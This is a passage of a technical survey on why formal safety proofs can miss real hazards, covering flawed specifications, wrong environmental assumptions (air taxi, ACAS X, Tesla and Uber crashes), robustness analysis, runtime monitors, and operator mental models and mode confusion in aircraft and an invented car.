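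The same errors occur in specifications that AI systems write. *VerusEval* (2026), which studies specifications for the program verifier Verus, notes that every program passes if its precondition can never be true or its postcondition is always true. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor. The model gpt5.3-codex wrote a specification that only ruled out pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6.

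*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formalized mathematical theorem that had passed a check of its meaning even though its hypotheses contradicted each other. The project now uses a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the hypotheses are most likely contradictory.

### From hazards to formal requirements for a dressing robot

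*Plenty to FRET About* formalises 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The requirements, written in ordinary English, came from earlier analyses of human error and robot behaviour. Two researchers rewrote them in the structured English of NASA's tool FRET, which has separate fields for the condition, timing and response. An expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every result. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the robot expert to clear up ambiguities.

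The result was 117 distinct formal requirements, because some of the original requirements contained several obligations and others were duplicates. For example, a requirement about users who get in the robot's way became three, one of which duplicated a requirement from a different stage of dressing.

Timing was prominent in the formal requirements, with "immediately" appearing in 44 of them, "before" in 38 and "within" in 10. In Sun and Fleming's terms, "immediately" and "within" create must-start windows, while "before" creates a must-not-start window. For instance, the robot may not confirm that it has found a garment until it has validated the find. These counts suggest that a hazard analysis can produce many timing constraints if the notation has a place for them. But "immediately" means at the same step of the formal model, so meeting such a requirement does not show that the real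 robot stops without delay.

The researchers also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. They based these figures on the robot expert's experience of laboratory dressing experiments. A robot that misses one potential collision in ten would satisfy the 0.9 requirement. *Plenty to FRET About* acknowledges that FRET can reveal that a number is missing but can't determine what it should be.

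Some requirements also lost meaning when they were formalized. One required the robot to listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another required it to stop the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same formal statement, that the audio stops once the robot detects speech. A robot that never listens would satisfy this statement vacuously, because it would never detect speech.

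A realisability check also found that some requirements conflicted. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk, but two others required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming if the spoken command was incomplete or the background noise was too loud. The researchers proposed a revision and repeated the check, but they do not report the outcome. The check also showed that the robot's initial state was underspecified in four of the six categories of requirement. Several checks timed out. FRET also ignores probabilities when it checks realisability, so this analysis did not test the 0.9 threshold.

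### Requirements that nobody wrote

Even a perfect translation leaves out any requirement that is missing from the original list. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for such omissions. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. Five experts reviewed the scheme. In a later test on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields from aviation to healthcare, 412 fitted a subcategory and the other 36 fitted only a broad category.

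Few of the 448 requirements concerned the limits of normal operation. One covered recovering from a failure, three covered starting or restarting the system, and four covered overriding it or shutting it down. None covered warning the operator that a decision aid had reached its limits. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that existing specifications have a gap around failure, restart and handover. The original collection also had only 9 requirements for monitoring the person, and the later one had only 15. The experts said that existing requirements include little about what a robot should know about its human teammate, and warned against assuming that people always comply.

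These counts are only modest evidence of a gap. A single well-written override requirement may be enough for one system. The original collection had 11 requirements on failure recovery and another 11 on override and shutdown. The sources were also in English and mostly Western.

At least five of the dressing robot's 146 requirements describe how to recover from a failure, so a hazard analysis can fill some of the gap that general standards leave. But only one concerns monitoring the team's performance, even though the robot works in contact with a person who may move at any moment.

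## Wrong assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings

A system can have the right safety constraints and still be unsafe if the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is wrong. The model may leave out behavior that occurs in the real process. For example, if other drivers in the model always signal before changing lanes, the proof doesn't cover drivers who don't. The model may also include behavior that is impossible in the real process. If the car in the model can stop within five seconds on an icy road, the design relies on an ability that the real car doesn't have.

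A model that allows behavior impossible in the real world is dangerous only when the design depends on that behavior. If other cars in the model can accelerate faster than any real car, the checker may report collisions that could never happen. Engineers waste time on these false alarms, but the error doesn't cause them to miss a real danger.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's observation that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process it controls does not match that process. A wrong design model can cause such a mismatch because engineers design the controller to suit that model.

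### Pairing each constraint with its assumptions

Method 2, the second step of STPA+, is a way to set the limits of the model. Sun and Fleming start from a general description of any controlled process:

(u(t), x(t), p) —f→ (ẋ, y(t))

Here, u is the control input, x is the state of the process, p is a set of parameters, ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and y is the output. The mechanism f determines ẋ and y from u, x and p. For a car, u could be the pressure on the brake, x the speed, p the car's mass and y its path along the road.

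The designer then has to decide what values each of these may take. Sun and Fleming list five sources of constraints:

- The mechanism f may work only for some inputs.
- The environment, meaning everything outside the designer's control, may limit which inputs can occur.
- The environment may also limit which outputs are acceptable.
- Equipment and people have limited capacities, which constrain both inputs and outputs.
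- The ranges have to be mathematically consistent with f. For example, a car's speed and braking force determine how quickly it can stop.

A constraint often holds only under certain conditions, so the designer writes it with its assumptions, in the form {constraint | assumption about the system or human | assumption about the environment}. If a constraint has no assumption, or an assumption has no constraint, the designer has to justify the omission.

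### An air taxi coming in to land

Sun and Fleming apply this to an electric air taxi that descends to a landing site at a constant angle, γ. They use symbols for all the limits, and the numbers below are invented.

| Source of the constraint | Permitted angle | Assumption about the air taxi | Assumption about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism that holds the angle constant | Γ₁: 4° to 12° | Battery above 30% | Crosswind below 20 knots |
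| The landing site, which must keep traffic away from the next pad | Γ₃: 6° or more | None | The site is operating normally |
| The air taxi's capacity | Γ₄: 3° to 9° | Payload below 400 kg | Local elevation below 1,500 m |

The other two sources don't apply to the angle in this example. The angle has to satisfy all three constraints, so it must lie in Γ₁ ∩ Γ₃ ∩ Γ₄, which is 6° to 9°. That range is valid only if all five assumptions hold.

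Suppose engineers prove that a controller that always descends at 8° lands safely under those assumptions. If the crosswind rises to 25 knots, the proof is still correct, but it only covers crosswinds below 20 knots, so it doesn't apply to this landing. The air taxi might or might not hold its angle, and the engineers would need another analysis or a flight test to find out.

In an emergency, the landing site may open a backup pad that requires a steeper descent. If that descent must be at least 10°, no angle works, because the air taxi can't exceed 9° with its permitted payload. A proof that covers only normal operation would not reveal this conflict. Writing "the site is operating normally" next to the 6° limit at least gives a designer a reason to ask what happens when it isn't.

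Method 2 still depends on someone thinking of the right assumptions. The example includes crosswind but not tailwind, which would also change the air taxi's path over the ground. Checking the five sources can help the designer find assumptions, but it doesn't show that the list of assumptions is complete.

### The safe regions of ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the FAA began developing to replace an older one called TCAS. It gives pilots vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The advice comes largely from a big table of scores that a computer optimised in advance.

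In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a safe region for each piece of advice the system gives. Each region is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. They used a theorem prover to prove these regions correct, then compared them with the advice in the system's table at about 648.6 billion points.

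*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a compact version of the theorem, which looks like this with L for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or keeps the old advice. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advice, and the aircraft move. If the aircraft start in the safe region, they never have a near collision.

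The 2015 analysis makes four main assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. For most advice, these are 5 seconds and a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (g/4).

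A calculation with the model's equations shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responds immediately with an acceleration of g/4 gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. A pilot who flies level for 5 seconds before responding needs 10.6 seconds. But the model with a delay also covers pilots who accelerate downwards at up to g/3 before they comply. In the worst case, the aircraft takes about 30 seconds from the advice to get 100 feet above where it started.

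For a pilot who responds after 3 seconds, Jeannin and colleagues found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points, or about 15.2 billion. At each of these, the table's advice fell outside the safe region, although other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% include unsafe points where no available advice met the safety conditions.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They would have passed each other safely, but the table's advice was "do not climb", and obeying it put them on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers set out to improve that estimate.

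However, the 2015 model assumed that pilots would follow each piece of advice forever, while ACAS X can often correct its first advice. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore added a test of whether later advice could still prevent a near collision. The original test found about 15 billion counterexamples, while the new one found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one counterexample from the new test, both aircraft were descending, and the table's advice was to maintain the descent. Even the strongest later advice to descend could not have prevented a near collision, but starting to climb would have.

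Even these counterexamples don't prove that ACAS X would cause a collision. The safety conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an encounter can violate them and still end safely. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them and can produce advice that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. It also omitted sensor errors and the adjustments ACAS X makes when an aircraft is near the ground or coordinating with another equipped aircraft.

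The most doubtful assumption about the surroundings is that the other aircraft flies straight. Jeannin and colleagues defended it by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time, but a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching has a good reason to manoeuvre. The two pilots may also act on different instructions, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which followed conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control.

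Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two independent pilots. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the other does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

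This proof covers more behaviour by the other aircraft, but its conclusion about the pilot's own aircraft is weaker. The earlier theorem covered every way of complying with the advice, while the new one shows only that a suitable manoeuvre exists, not that the pilot will choose it. Overestimating what the pilot's aircraft can do also becomes dangerous, because the real aircraft might not be able to fly that manoeuvre.

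### Road users that a design leaves out

In the ACAS X work, the assumptions were at least explicit. Two car crashes show what can happen when a design cannot handle an ordinary event on the road, though they are examples of the modelling error and not of a failed proof.

In May 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot feature hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe cites the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that Tesla had not designed the automation to detect a truck crossing in front of the car, and that the automation could not do so. The NTSB also criticised a design that let the driver rely too heavily on the automation.

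In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's accident report found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The system's design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. This omission was only part of the explanation, since the NTSB gave the probable cause as the distracted safety driver's failure to monitor the road.

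A formal model could easily contain the same gap. If pedestrians in the model appear only at crosswalks, a car that ignores them everywhere else satisfies the property "the car never hits a pedestrian". The pairing rule in Method 2 might help, because next to the constraint "pedestrians enter the road only at crosswalks" the designer would have to write something like "all pedestrians obey the traffic rules". A reviewer would immediately recognise this second statement as false, although the problem is easier to see after the crash.

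### How far the surroundings may deviate

One remedy is to calculate how wrong the assumptions can be before the property fails. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines a system's robustness as the largest set of unexpected environmental behaviours under which the property still holds. Ordinary verification checks that the machine M and its expected environment E together satisfy the property P. The robustness analysis finds all the environmental behaviour under which M satisfies P, then removes the behaviour already in E, leaving the unexpected behaviour that M can tolerate.

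The main example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to fatal overdoses. The machine has an electron mode and a much more powerful X-ray mode, which is safe only with a protective spreader in place. The environment is the operator, who is supposed to choose a mode, confirm it and fire the beam. The design is safe if the operator does exactly this. But an operator might choose X-ray by mistake, go back, select the electron mode, confirm it and fire. If the machine hasn't finished switching, it delivers the X-ray beam without the spreader.

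A redesigned machine doesn't let the operator fire until the switch is complete. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the original and found that it handled every class of operator deviation the original could, plus three more. An engineer can therefore use the analysis to compare two designs that both pass ordinary verification.

However, the usefulness of the answer depends on the property being checked. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a simple network protocol that was supposed to work only over a perfect channel. They were surprised to find that it was robust when the channel corrupted a control bit, because the property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, whether or not the received bit matched the one sent.

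Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, represent deviations as extra moves between the states of the environment model. If Q is the set of states, A the set of actions and R the set of expected moves, a deviation d adds moves to R:

d ⊆ Q × A × Q, and the new set of moves is R ∪ d

The analysis only needs to add moves to the model, because removing one can't make a safe system violate a safety property. But each new move must use states and actions the model already contains. If the air taxi's model has one state for light crosswind and another for strong crosswind, the analysis can add a missing move between them. If the model doesn't include wind, the analysis can't show that wind matters.

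There are also far too many conceivable deviations to check them all, and most are physically impossible. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) calculate that a small manufacturing cell, with one machine and room to store one part, has 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of deviations. They used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list the realistic deviations, and then a conventional algorithm to check which of those the system could withstand.

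For the Therac-25, the list from GPT-5.2 included the dangerous change of mode. However, both lists were incomplete:

| System | Realistic deviations from GPT-5.2 | Realistic deviations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cell | 16 of 18 proposed | 14 of 26 proposed | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 6 of 9 proposed | 8 of 21 proposed | 5 |
| Communication protocol | 10 of 16 proposed | 60 of 168 proposed | 5 |

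For the communication protocol, Claude found at least 55 realistic deviations that GPT-5.2 missed, and missed at least 5 that GPT-5.2 found. Newer language models may miss fewer. But the check that follows covers only the deviations the model lists, and a longer list makes it much slower. With Claude's lists, the check failed to finish within 24 hours for two of the three systems.

Other methods deal with quantities that vary continuously, such as wind speed or mass. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a search for the smallest change in a system's parameters that makes a learned controller violate its property. For the air taxi, that change could be a combination of crosswind and payload. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) gives a condition under which a controller designed for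 an undisturbed system remains correct for every disturbance up to a given size. In both cases, someone still has to choose which parameters or disturbances to consider.

### Checking assumptions during operation

The second remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that checks conditions while the system is operating. The air taxi could measure its battery level, payload and the crosswind, look up the local elevation, and contact the landing site to check that it was operating normally. If any of the five assumptions was false, the air taxi would switch to a fallback, such as holding its position or diverting. Sun and Fleming suggest that engineers could use STPA+ to design such monitors for older systems and AI-based systems, but they leave this for future work.

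ModelPlex derives monitors from a verified model that check whether the real system is behaving as the model predicts. Jeannin and colleagues proposed using the same approach in ACAS X. The system would check that its advice fell within the safe region before giving it to the pilot, and would replace any advice outside it with safe advice where possible. This would prevent the bad "do not climb" advice in the counterexample. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues go further with a controller that chooses among sequences of actions and uses proofs to keep its choices safe during operation.

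These guarantees also depend on the model's assumptions. Advice that passes the safe-region check can still be unsafe if the other aircraft then turns, because the region assumes straight flight. A second check could detect the turn, but only once it had begun, which may be too late to avoid a near collision. The assumption that the pilot responds within five seconds has the same problem, because a monitor can't be sure it is false until the five seconds are over.

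A monitor also can't check what it can't observe. In the Williston crash, a monitor that used the same information as the car's control system would probably have missed the truck too. A monitor in the Tempe car might have caught the problem, since the car had detected something in the road and the monitor could have compared the object's movement with its predicted path. But it would also have needed a safe response to a mismatch, such as slowing down early.

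A system can also respond to a broken assumption by changing its specification. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) concerns this for GR(1), a class of temporal-logic specifications from which software can generate controllers automatically. Engineers usually prefer the weakest possible assumptions, because the system can then work in a wider range of surroundings. But if adaptation weakens them too far, the controller has to cope with almost any conditions and can often guarantee very little. For example, an air taxi that stops assuming a limit on the crosswind may also have to give up its guarantee of a safe descent.

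## What the operator knows about the machine

Engineers can describe a vehicle and its surroundings correctly but give its operator a display, manual or training that doesn't make clear which state the machine is in or what it will do next. This error can occur even when the machine satisfies its safety property and someone who fully understood it could do the task. Checking a property of the machine alone can't reveal the error. If the engineers removed every label from the display, the machine's states and moves would stay the same, and the same proof would succeed.

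Psychologists call an operator's understanding of a machine a mental model. One common failure is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in. Bad training can cause similar mistakes. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) describes the 1992 crash of Copa Airlines flight 201, whose captain had a faulty attitude indicator and a working backup. Investigators believe the captain tried to switch to the backup but, because of an outdated training module, sent the faulty readings to the co-pilot's display instead. A manual can also omit a function, as the Boeing 737 MAX's did.

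### Running the machine and the mental model together

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann set out a method for finding these errors:

1. Describe the machine as a set of states and moves, including the moves it makes by itself.
2. Decide which differences between states matter for the task, such as whether the car or the driver is steering.
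3. Write a user model, which contains the states and moves that an operator would expect from the display, the manual and the training.
4. Run the two models together. Each state of this composite model is a pair, made up of the machine's real state and the state the operator expects.
5. Search the pairs for three kinds of defect.

In an error state, the operator expects one mode and the machine is in another. In a blocking state, the operator can trigger a change that the user model doesn't contain. In an augmenting state, the user model contains a change that the machine won't make.

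In a new version of the invented car, the alert is simplified to a single state. After the driver takes control, the automation stays on standby for a while and then shuts down to save power. During standby, one press of the button gives control back to the car. After the shutdown, the first press only wakes the automation, and a second press gives the car control.

| State | Display | After a button press | What the car may do by itself |
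|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | AUTO | Standby | Go to Alert |
| Alert | TAKE OVER | Standby | Brake and go to Stopped |
| Standby | DRIVER | Auto | Shut down and go to Off |
| Off | DRIVER | Standby | Nothing |
| Stopped | STOPPED | Standby | Nothing |

Starting from Auto, the car can reach only these five states. It never enters Nobody, so the safety property holds. The display also looks adequate, because it is always right about who should be driving. But the manual has a single rule for the DRIVER display, which is that a press gives control to the car. Here is one sequence in both models:

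| Event | Machine | What the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Auto | AUTO |
| The driver presses the button | Standby | DRIVER |
| The automation shuts down without any visible sign | Off | DRIVER |
| The driver presses the button | Standby | AUTO |

The last row is an error state. The driver expects the car to steer and may let go of the wheel. The display still reads DRIVER, so a driver who checks it before letting go will notice the problem, but the display gave no warning before the press.

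Small changes to the example produce the other two defects. If a press after the shutdown did nothing, the pair (Off, DRIVER) would be an augmenting state, because the manual describes a change that the car wouldn't make. If the manual left out the rule that a press gives control to the car, the pair (Standby, DRIVER) would be a blocking state. A driver who bumped the button could then hand over control without expecting to.

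A better manual would not be enough to fix this design, because even a driver who had memorised all five states would see the same display in Standby and Off. The engineers could make the display read READY in Standby so that drivers can tell the two states apart. Alternatively, they could make a single press give control to the car from either state, so that drivers don't need to know which of the two it is in.

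Degani and Heymann applied their method to the autopilot of a modern airliner. As the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot begins to level off. If the pilot then dials in a different altitude, the autopilot may level off there, or it may keep climbing without limit. The outcome depends on how the new altitude compares with the altitude at which levelling off began, but the display didn't show the altitude at which levelling off began. Pilots trained on this rule would still have lacked the information they needed to apply it.

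### Altitude capture on the MD-88

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, also runs a machine and a mental model side by side but looks only for the moment when they diverge. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The MD-88's autopilot has a capture function, which the pilot arms to stop a climb at a chosen altitude. When the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches to a levelling-off mode and disarms the capture function. If the pilot then selects a climb mode, the aircraft stops levelling off and climbs with no altitude limit, because the capture function is no longer armed.

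One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. At about 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button to climb at a constant airspeed, and three seconds later the autopilot began to level off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the wheel that sets the vertical speed, which put the autopilot back into a climb mode. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The level-off function had been armed but was no longer armed, and the only sign of the change was that a small window went blank.

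Rushby's imagined pilot has a simple mental model, in which the capture function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot disarms it. The levelling-off mode plays no part. In the machine, two conditions mean that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude: the capture function is armed, or the autopilot is levelling off. The two models agree when

expected capture = (capture armed ∨ levelling off)

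A program called Murφ searched every reachable state for a violation. It took 0.24 seconds to find the surprise that the simulator crew had experienced, and it then found others in attempted repairs to the design.

| Design | Sequence that Murφ found | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, approach the altitude, select vertical speed | The pilot expects the aircraft to level off, but it climbs without limit |
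| Capture stays armed until the autopilot holds an altitude | Arm capture, select altitude hold | Altitude hold disarms capture, but the pilot expects it to stay armed |
| Altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Arm capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot expects to have cancelled the capture, but the aircraft still levels off |
| The capture button has no effect during levelling off | None | None |

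Leveson and Palmer found the original surprise by examining a formal specification by hand, and they proposed the first repair. They warned that it might conflict with other goals, but they didn't report the problem with altitude hold. Rushby doesn't claim that the model matches the real autopilot, so the later surprises may not occur in an aircraft, but they show that a repair can create a new mismatch.

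The final success followed a repair that changed the mental model as well as the machine. Rushby blocked the whole rule for a button press during levelling off, including the part that updates the pilot's expectation. The imagined pilot therefore knows that the press had no effect, although the mental model was supposed to omit the levelling-off mode. A real pilot who didn't know this could still believe that the press had cancelled the capture.

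Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose expectation about the capture function can flip at any moment. Murφ found many errors until Rushby added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed and assumed that the pilot checks the light before every action. With these changes, the pilot always correctly predicted the result of their own actions.

But the simulated MD-88 already had such an indicator, the window that went blank. If we run the same check on the original design and assume the pilot reads the blank window, the modeled pilot expects an unlimited climb, so the check misses the crew's surprise. The model treats reading a display as certain and instantaneous, but the captain had a tenth of a second to read the window.

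### Generating a mental model automatically

In both methods, someone has to write the mental model. In *A bisimulation-based approach to the analysis of human-computer interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) start from the machine instead and ask what an operator would have to know to control it.

They separate commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which the operator receives. A mental model allows "full control" if the following holds after every sequence of commands and observations that the machine and the mental model can share:

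C(s) = C(m) and O(s) ⊆ O(m)

Here, s is any state the machine may be in, m is the state of the mental model, C is the set of available commands, and O is the set of observations that may come next. The operator therefore knows exactly which commands are available and never receives an observation that the mental model rules out, though the mental model may allow observations that never occur.

A program generates a mental model by merging machine states that the operator does not need to distinguish, until no more can be merged. Combéfis and Pecheur prove that the result is a minimal full-control model if the machine meets a determinism condition. The condition is roughly that two states that look the same to the operator must not require different commands. They tried a prototype on a simple air conditioner model.

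Full control can be too weak a property if it covers only which commands are available. In the five-state car, the button works in every state. A driver could have full control with a mental model that has only one state, in which the button always does something and the display may change to anything. That model would be useless for predicting who will be steering. Combéfis and Pecheur therefore extend their approach to operating modes, so that the mental model must also track the machine's mode.

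With modes included, the two repairs to the car require mental models of different sizes. If the display reads READY in Standby, the driver needs five states. If one press gives control to the car from both Standby and Off, those two states merge and the driver needs only four. Rushby suggests measuring how much a design demands of its operator by the size of the simplest adequate mental model. By that measure, changing the machine is a better repair than changing the display.

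Sometimes no adequate mental model exists. In the version of the car where a press does nothing after the shutdown, a driver who sees DRIVER can't know whether the command is available, and training can't change that. *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) presents a learning algorithm that generates mental models. When no adequate model exists, the algorithm returns a counterexample that engineers can use to find the cause. In the paper's comparison with merging states, neither method was clearly better overall, but the learning algorithm worked on more types of system.

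### Logics of knowledge and belief

Another approach is to write statements about knowledge directly, such as "the driver knows that the automation is off". *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) uses the usual definition, in which a person knows a statement if it is true in every world they consider possible. A driver who sees DRIVER in the five-state car considers both Standby and Off possible. They know that they are supposed to be steering, because that is true in both, but not whether the next press will give control to the car.

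Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use this idea to test interfaces. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which comes from the display, from mental-model knowledge, the inferences the operator has learned to make. They require the operator's knowledge to be sound (true) and adequate (enough for the operator to always recognise when the system violates its specification). Their case study is the Therac-25 radiation machine.

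Ahrenbach uses one such logic, Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, to analyse the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice probably blocked a speed sensor, and the airspeed indicators showed different speeds. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, a mode with fewer protections against a stall. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard.

In the logic, K means "the pilot knows", B means "the pilot believes", and p is the condition under which pulling up hard is safe. For this action, p is that the aircraft is in Normal Law and all three airspeed readings are normal. The argument runs as follows:

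1. The pilot pulled up, and the logic assumes that pilots act only if they believe the action is safe. So B p.
2. But p was false, and nobody can know something false. So ¬K p.
3. The logic also assumes that people who believe something believe that they know it. So B K p.
4. If the pilot had known that they didn't know p, they would also have believed that they didn't know it, which contradicts step 3. So ¬K ¬K p.

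The pilot didn't know that the action was safe, and didn't realize they didn't know. Ahrenbach checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, and related the result to the official report's criticism that the cockpit didn't display the critical information clearly.

The proof is correct, but it reveals little about this pilot. Ahrenbach also proved that the same conclusion follows for anyone who takes any action whose safety condition is false. The conclusion about this pilot depends mostly on the first step. Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the pilot's inputs is a mistaken belief that the aircraft was in Normal Law. But a startled pilot might pull back on the stick without any belief about modes. And if we take the first step literally, the pilot believed that all three airspeed readings were normal just after a disagreement between them had disconnected the autopilot.

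The logic is more useful as a source of requirements for a display. Ahrenbach defines one property that holds if, whenever an action's safety condition is false, the pilot knows it is false, and a weaker one that holds if the pilot at least knows that they don't know it to be true. Ahrenbach also proposes a monitor that would detect an unsafe input, infer which readings the pilot had missed, and dim less important information until the pilot corrected the input. Its inferences would depend on the same assumption about why pilots act.

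These logics also assume that people are perfect reasoners. Ahrenbach weakens some of the usual assumptions about knowledge, but keeps the rules that everyone knows every theorem of the logic and that anyone who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q. Together, these rules imply that the pilot knows every logical consequence of what they know.

This idealisation can hide a bad interface. Suppose the manual for the five-state car says that the automation shuts down exactly 60 seconds after the driver takes control, and the car has a clock. A perfect reasoner who has read the manual and noted the time always knows whether the car is in Standby or Off, so the interface passes verification, even though a real driver in traffic is unlikely to count the seconds.

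Moses and Shamo respond to this problem by giving the operator only a small set of deductions and limiting how many the operator can make at a given moment. The analyst still has to choose the deductions and the limit, and if these are too generous, the problem with the clock returns. Moses and Shamo also assume that the display is clear and the operator reads it correctly.

Few researchers have applied logics of knowledge to human operators. Wang and Pinto suggest two possible reasons: there is no established way to connect the formal "possible worlds" to what goes on in a person's head, and efficient software for checking such models is scarce.

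### Where the mental model comes from

All of these methods assume that someone can write down what an operator believes, or at least would need to believe. Rushby acknowledges that a mental model cannot be read directly from a person's head. Researchers could in principle use observation, questionnaires or experiments, but Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, calls this difficult and expensive, and argues that it is also unnecessary. In his view, most automation surprises in the literature happened because the design was so poor that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. An analyst can therefore use a generic model based on the controls, the displays and the manual.

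This reply works well for finding faults. If a reasonable expectation based on the manual leads to an unlimited climb, the designers have something to fix, even if some pilots would anticipate the climb. The reply works much less well as evidence that a design is safe, because a pilot with a different mental model may still be surprised. Rushby accepts this limit and describes the method as a search for likely errors, which doesn't prove that there are none.

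The evidence for the method also comes mostly from surprises that were already known. Rushby and colleagues applied it to the autopilots of the MD-88, the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, and in each case a plausible mental model exposed the scenarios that had already surprised pilots. Analysts who already know about a surprise can, even unintentionally, choose a mental model that will reveal it. Rushby presents predicting surprises in new designs as the next step.

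Mental models also change with experience. Rushby draws on Denis Javaux, who proposed that operators start with the fairly detailed model they learned in training, then simplify it by forgetting transitions and conditions they rarely meet and by merging similar rules. Rushby suggests that a program could simplify a model based on the manual in the same way, and a model checker could then test the result against the machine.

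In the five-state car, this test would favour the same repair as before. Drivers who rarely reach Off might forget that its first press only wakes the automation, or merge its rule with the one for Standby. The error state then comes back if the repaired design depends on drivers telling READY from DRIVER, but the merged rule is still correct if one press gives control to the car from both states.

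It is also unclear whether a list of states and moves is the right form for a mental model. Rushby cites some experimental evidence that people think in chains of actions towards a goal, although those who understand a system deeply may think more in terms of its states. Rushby also notes that the method doesn't cover operators who fail to recall the right mental model or have too much to attend to.

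The full-control approach derives the required mental model from the machine, so it does not address what operators actually believe. Engineers can show that an adequate model exists, but trainers then have to teach it and find out whether operators learned it. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) addresses how people can learn to interact safely with a complex system, using full-control models as the target.

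*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* uses a more recent alternative, learning a finite-state model of the person from a simulation of human thinking. The simulation, called ACT-R, has settings for memory decay, learning rate and random noise, which can represent differences between people. The learned model is the automation's prediction of how the driver will behave, not a description of what the driver believes about the car.

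ACT-R's behaviour is too complex for the learned model to capture exactly, and the random tests used to compare the two may miss rare behaviour. The method includes a loop for correcting the model, but the researchers did not use it in their driving case study, and it is not guaranteed to converge.

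## What the operator is assumed to do

A driver can understand a car perfectly and still press the wrong button, or press the right one too late. A proof misses these errors when its model assumes that the operator always behaves correctly, answering every alert and doing every step in order and on time. The proof may be right about that operator, but it doesn't cover the people who will use the machine.

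The contract for the original invented car assumes that the driver always answers the alert in time. A driver who falls asleep breaks this assumption, even if they know exactly what the alert means.

### Generating errors from a task model

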